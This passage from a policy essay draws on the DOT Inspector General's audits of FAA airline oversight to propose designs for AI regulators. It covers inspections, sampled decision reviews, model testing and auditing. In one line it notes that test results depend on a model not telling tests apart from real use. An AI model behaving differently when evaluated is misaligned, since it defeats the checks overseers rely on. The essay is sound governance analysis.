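Amodei is one of several writers who have recommended aviation as a model for AI regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he proposed that the US base its AI regulation on agencies like the FAA. Outside evaluators would test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model that presented an unacceptable risk. Amodei added that the comparison might soon stop fitting if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes.

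Higgins suggested in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that the AI industry could learn from how airlines became safe. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems while they are in use, stresses that aviation keeps operators, regulators and accident investigators separate. It argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicize them.

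Others doubt that all of aviation's methods can be applied to AI. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that engineers can check ordinary aircraft software against exact requirements, which they can't do with a neural network. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) concludes that aviation's requirements can apply to the documents that govern an AI system but not to the system itself.

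*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats aviation as both an example and a warning. It reports that Boeing itself certified 96 percent of the 737 MAX's parts, and that 39 percent of the employees meant to represent the FAA's interests felt "undue pressure" from management. It also warns that auditors without technical expertise can become "rubber stamps".

These papers mostly discuss how the FAA certifies aircraft and how the industry learns from accidents. The OIG's audits are narrower and cover how inspectors deal with an airline's own judgements. The OIG addressed its audits to the FAA, so applying their findings to AI regulators is an inference.

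### The argument and its premises

The inference can be set out in four steps:

1. Rules that make a company assess its own risks protect the public only if the regulator can judge those assessments.
2. At the airlines the OIG audited, the FAA often failed to judge them, despite long experience, thousands of inspectors and detailed technical rules.
3. A new AI regulator will have less experience, fewer staff and fewer technical rules.
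4. It is therefore likely to fail in the same way unless someone designs it differently.

The opening premise is too strong as a general claim. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) favor rules of this kind for AI because the technology is too varied and changes too fast for fixed standards. They cite evidence that toxic air pollution fell in states that made companies plan how to prevent it, and that foodborne illness fell after food producers had to adopt safety plans. But officials can measure emissions and count illnesses, so they can tell whether the plans work even if they are poor judges of plans. The premise is much more plausible for the severe risks in AI laws, because officials can't count catastrophes that have never happened and have little to go on except the quality of the company's reasoning.

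Even under a weak regulator, a company that has to write down its risks may notice one it had missed. Rules about process can therefore do some good, though probably most at companies that were already careful. Coglianese and Crum themselves warn that without continuing oversight, companies may "go through the motions".

What a regulator finds also depends on whether it checks that a company follows its own framework or that the framework is good enough. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) calls the first a compliance review and the second an adequacy review. A compliance review would probably have missed the problem at American Airlines, which could follow its own rating procedure and still rate a broken evacuation slide as a moderate risk.

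The audits suggest that the FAA had inspectors who could evaluate airlines' risk assessments but rarely asked them to, which is a more hopeful finding than a lack of ability would be. The FAA had never told inspectors how to evaluate these assessments, so those overseeing Southwest mostly didn't try. When six inspectors overseeing American did try, they found 27 problems.

Too few resources were not the FAA's only problem. It also had to retrain thousands of people whose work had been checking manuals and airplanes. A new AI regulator can hire people to judge risk arguments from the start, and being small may help. This weakens the case that a regulator with even fewer resources would do worse than the FAA.

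A new AI regulator will have less experience and fewer technical rules than the FAA. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for regulating frontier AI and found that policymakers would still have to build most of the measurement methods, risk thresholds and assessor institutions the proposal relied on. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers existing government institutions "poorly equipped to evaluate" the risks of frontier models. Recruitment will also be difficult. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, studied how ready the FAA was to regulate AI in aviation and named talent as a challenge likely to affect the whole federal government.

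Staff numbers are harder to compare. The whole EU AI Office had about 125 people in 2025, while the FAA has more than 4,000 inspectors, but those inspectors cover many airlines, repair stations and other businesses. A hypothetical AI regulator with 100 specialists overseeing five developers would have 20 specialists per developer.

A regulator that copies the FAA's forms but doesn't tell its staff how to judge risk assessments will probably get similar results.

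### The audited airlines were not typical

The OIG mostly chose airlines that already showed signs of trouble, so an AI regulator can't use the audits to estimate how often its own reviews will fail. But the audits do show, at several large airlines, that an experienced regulator can accept poor risk assessments for years without noticing, and the argument relies only on that. Some of the causes, such as the missing guidance on risk assessments, affected FAA oversight nationwide.

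The average quality of oversight matters less in AI than in aviation. If one FAA office in 50 is weak, most passengers still fly on airlines that other offices oversee. With only five frontier developers, one weak inspection team would leave one of them without proper oversight, perhaps the one with the most capable model.

### Why weak oversight did not make flying dangerous

Higgins wrote that the risk of dying on a US airline had been almost zero over the previous five years. If the FAA's oversight of risk assessments was as poor as the audits suggest, perhaps such oversight isn't very important, and an AI regulator could do without it.

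The more likely explanation is that airline passengers have many other protections. AI has weaker versions of these, or none:

| Protection | Airlines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the product | The FAA certifies an aircraft design before passengers fly on it | California, New York and the EU don't require official approval before release |
| Numerical limits | Engineers must show that critical functions fail rarely enough | No generally accepted limits |
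| Accident record | Many decades of accidents to learn from | A short record with few severe cases |
| Backups | A second pilot and a second engine | Automated monitoring that outsiders can rarely check |
| Extent of one failure | Usually one airplane | Possibly every copy of a model |

When Southwest's loading figures were wrong, the airplane still had a certified design with safety margins and two trained pilots. If an AI developer mistakenly rates a risk as "low", there may be far fewer other safeguards.

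*Bounding the Black Box* reports that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under the main aircraft standard, DO-178. That claim depends on a narrow meaning of "failure". In the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software did what its designers had specified, but the specification was flawed. Certification protected passengers less when the FAA relied heavily on the manufacturer's judgement, which is the same weakness the OIG found in the oversight of airlines.

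Brundage and colleagues note that airlines also have a strong commercial reason to be safe, because people would fly much less if they thought it was dangerous. AI companies have some of this incentive, but customers can't easily see a small risk of catastrophe, and most of the harm could fall on people who never used the product.

### Team inspections at a few developers

The FAA can't send six people to every airline for six months, but there are few frontier AI developers. The inspection at American took at most three person-years. A regulator that did the same at five developers every year would need up to 15 full-time inspectors, a quarter of the roughly 60 the FAA assigned to American alone.

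This is a good answer to the worry about numbers. Ball and a co-author (2025) make a related argument for regulating the few large developers as companies, instead of focusing on particular models or uses.

The speed of AI development is harder to deal with. METR tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and its successor in September, so a six-month inspection of either model would have ended after a newer one appeared. An inspection team could avoid this by studying how the company makes risk decisions, which probably changes more slowly than its models do. The team could then examine the latest model in a shorter visit.

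In such a small field, inspectors will often know the people they inspect or hope to work with them later. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period for anyone moving between industry and auditing, in either direction. They also doubt that government can match private salaries, which is one reason they prefer private auditors with public oversight.

### Testing the models directly

An AI regulator can run the same model thousands of times and try to make it misbehave, without putting passengers at risk. Where the law allows such testing, the regulator doesn't have to rely on the developer's account of how the model behaves. Direct inspection can be valuable. When Southwest fully inspected its used aircraft, it found bad repairs on many of them.

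Tests can still leave a large risk undetected. Suppose a regulator runs 3,000 tests and the model does nothing dangerous in any of them. With 95 percent confidence, the true failure rate is below about one in 1,000. If the model receives a million similar requests a day, it could still fail dangerously up to about 1,000 times a day despite passing every test. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model can't distinguish the tests from real use.

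*We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica, 2026) argues that no one can test for every task, tool and setting in advance. Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who has co-founded several AI and data companies, would keep advance testing as a baseline but put the main effort into independent assessment of how systems behave in use. He calls this an "AI Safety Management System", though he doesn't discuss the airline version. An article in Lawfare argues, by contrast, that regulators have to act before release when a harm is irreversible, because a court can't undo it afterward.

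Both are right about different risks. A regulator can learn from a thousand cases of bad medical advice, but it can't learn about engineered pandemics from repeated cases.

Testing also doesn't cover everything a risk assessment depends on. A regulator can't find out from a model's answers whether thieves could copy it, whether the company monitors how its staff use it, or whether managers overruled an employee who objected to its release. Someone still has to read the company's files and decide whether its reasoning is sound.

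### Remote inspection of digital records

At United, a remote inspector couldn't see whether parts in a storeroom had tags. Most of the evidence at an AI developer is digital, including test results, code and records of what a model did. An inspector working remotely should therefore miss less at an AI developer than at an airline.

United's safety records were digital, but inspectors had trouble with them because the airline decided what appeared on the screen and didn't allow screenshots. An AI regulator's inspectors would have the same problem in a video meeting, even if the records were easy to read remotely.

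Auditors also need to visit in person to gather some evidence. Brundage and colleagues list several kinds of access for auditors, including watching a workflow from start to finish, attending meetings and talking casually with employees. An employee is more likely to mention an ignored warning over lunch than in a recorded call with a company lawyer present.

### Five failures and how to design against them

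Except where a named author proposed them, the following designs are inferences from the audits. The OIG did not recommend them for AI.

The finding about the FAA's unweighted scores applies only partly to AI regulators. A regulator overseeing five developers doesn't need a formula to decide which one to visit. But it could make the same mistake within a single company by averaging its scores for different risks. A developer might do well on cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research but badly on biological weapons, and the three good scores shouldn't offset the bad one. The regulator could ban averages across risks and require an inspection, or a written reason for not doing one, whenever any score is severe.

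The audit finding that applies most directly to AI regulators is that the FAA accepted Southwest's low-risk ratings, and the same mistake could do more damage in AI. Detailed rules on repairs and loading made it clear that the FAA shouldn't have accepted the airline's ratings. AI has few such rules, so a developer's own rating may largely determine whether it releases a model. A regulator could make developers state in advance what test result would raise the rating, which would make it harder to explain away a bad result later. The regulator's staff could also rate a sample of risks before seeing the developer's ratings.

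Ratings should also expire when the system they describe changes. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* notes that aviation has long required certification documents to state the conditions in which they are valid. An AI risk rating could apply only to a named version of a model with particular tools and safeguards. If the company then gave the model internet access, its old "low" rating would no longer be valid. Better documents won't necessarily make models safer, and the same paper says researchers would need data on actual failures to find out whether they do.

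The finding about shallow checklists applies to AI regulators almost unchanged, because confirming that a company has a safety framework is much easier than evaluating it. Rewriting the checklist questions would help a little, but requiring inspectors to trace real decisions, as the team at American Airlines did, would help more.

Restricted records are likely to be a bigger problem in AI than at airlines. A developer's files may contain trade secrets, or describe weaknesses in its monitoring that an attacker could use. A developer could reasonably object to a small government office keeping copies of everything. The law could instead let inspectors choose any record and read it in full on the company's premises. The regulator would keep a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that would show later whether anyone had changed it. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar compromise,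 in which only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

The regulator should also have to report publicly how many records it requested and how many it received, so that outsiders can see when a developer restricts access.

Inspectors of AI developers will leave items unobserved for different reasons than airline inspectors do. Travel will seldom be the obstacle, but they may run out of time or lack access to a version of the model without its safeguards. Sometimes nobody will know how to test for the risk. To avoid a repeat of the "not observable" answers at United, an AI regulator could require inspectors to choose between "the company refused", "we lacked time or staff" and "no reliable test exists". A refusal calls for legal action, a shortage calls for money, and a missing test calls for research. The regulator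 should not count any of these answers in the developer's favor.

### One checklist question and ten past decisions

This invented example compares two ways to inspect the same developer. The developer made 60 decisions about risk last year, such as whether to release a model or relax a safeguard.

One inspector has a checklist with the question "Does the developer have a documented process for assessing risk?" The inspector spends a morning reading the company's safety framework, finds a clear process and correctly answers "yes".

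Two other inspectors draw ten of the 60 decisions at random. For each one, they ask for the evidence the company had at the time and write down their own rating before looking at the company's. They get these results:

| Result | Decisions |
|---|---|
| The evidence supports the company's rating | 6 |
| The rating may be right, but the file lacks the evidence for it | 2 |
| The evidence supports a higher rating | 1 |
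| The company made no assessment | 1 |

The underrated risk was that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The company rated it "low" because volunteers with the model did no better on a laboratory planning task than volunteers with a search engine. According to the file, each volunteer with the model had it for two hours. In a study of the previous model, volunteers had 20 hours, and most of the benefit appeared after the fifth hour.

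In the case with no assessment, engineers gave a new model access to the company's internal code three weeks before its public release. The framework required an assessment only before release, so nobody did one before granting that access. The developer would still have truthfully answered "yes" to a stricter checklist question, such as "Did the developer assess every release?"

Reviewing ten decisions is enough to detect a widespread problem but not a rare one. If 12 of the 60 decisions were flawed, a random ten would include at least one of them 91 percent of the time. If only three were flawed, the chance would be 43 percent. The inspectors should therefore add any decision that preceded an incident or that an employee objected to, and report those separately so that they don't distort the random sample.

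If each decision takes two experts three days, the whole exercise takes 60 person-days per developer. For five developers, that is 300 person-days a year, or less than the work of two full-time staff.

Inspectors using this method will tend to judge a decision harshly if they know it turned out badly, so they should see only what the company knew at the time. Developers may also respond by writing better files without making better decisions. Inspectors can check for this by comparing some files with the messages and test records from the same week.

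A more serious weakness is that someone has to supply the list of 60. The DOT Office of Inspector General reported that the FAA's SMS office was concerned that Southwest might have devised a process that let it bypass required risk assessments. If an AI developer doesn't classify something as a risk decision, it never enters the sample. The regulator could look for omissions by comparing the list with records of computing use, since training or running a large model leaves a trace in those records.

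### An auditor for the AI regulator

Much of what the public knows about the FAA's failures at these airlines comes from an auditor outside the agency. The FAA also has an internal audit office, whose director asked for immediate action on Southwest's uninspected aircraft, possibly including suspending or revoking their certificates. The FAA responded by asking the airline for another risk assessment. An agency can easily overrule an internal auditor in private, even one who is expert and frank.

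An AI regulator would probably be subject to an outside auditor automatically. US federal departments have inspectors general, the European Court of Auditors audits the European Commission, and California and New York have officials who audit state agencies. It is harder to ensure that the auditor understands AI and can see the confidential files that developers give the regulator. If the law allows only the regulator to read those files, the auditor can't check whether the regulator reviewed them properly.

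Such an auditor could apply the ten-decision method to the regulator itself, by rejudging a random sample of the cases it had closed. The auditor would have to work faster than the OIG, which published its United audit about two years after announcing it. AI developers could release and replace several generations of models in that time. A small audit every six months would be less thorough, but the regulator would get the findings in time to use them.

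An auditor that can only recommend changes, like the OIG, may wait years for them. A legislature could require an AI regulator to carry out each of its auditor's recommendations by a fixed date or publish its reasons for refusing. The auditor should check a sample of new cases before closing a recommendation, because new guidance alone didn't stop FAA inspectors from missing repeated violations at SkyWest.

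An AI regulator that investigates an incident at a company it has just approved has a reason to play down its own mistakes. This supports the recommendation in *Beyond Training* to separate accident investigation from regulation. An independent investigator would have few catastrophes to study and would spend most of its time on near misses.

If private evaluators test AI models, someone must check the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the US board that oversees accounting firms, which could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. Such a body would need to hear about evaluators' mistakes. The private inspectors who approved Southwest's used aircraft had missed hundreds of repairs, but the FAA office that supervised them considered them "the best we have". According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, the local staff who found the problems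 didn't know how to report them to that office and had no access to the reporting system. An AI regulator that later finds a danger in an approved model should have to tell whoever accredits the evaluator that missed it.
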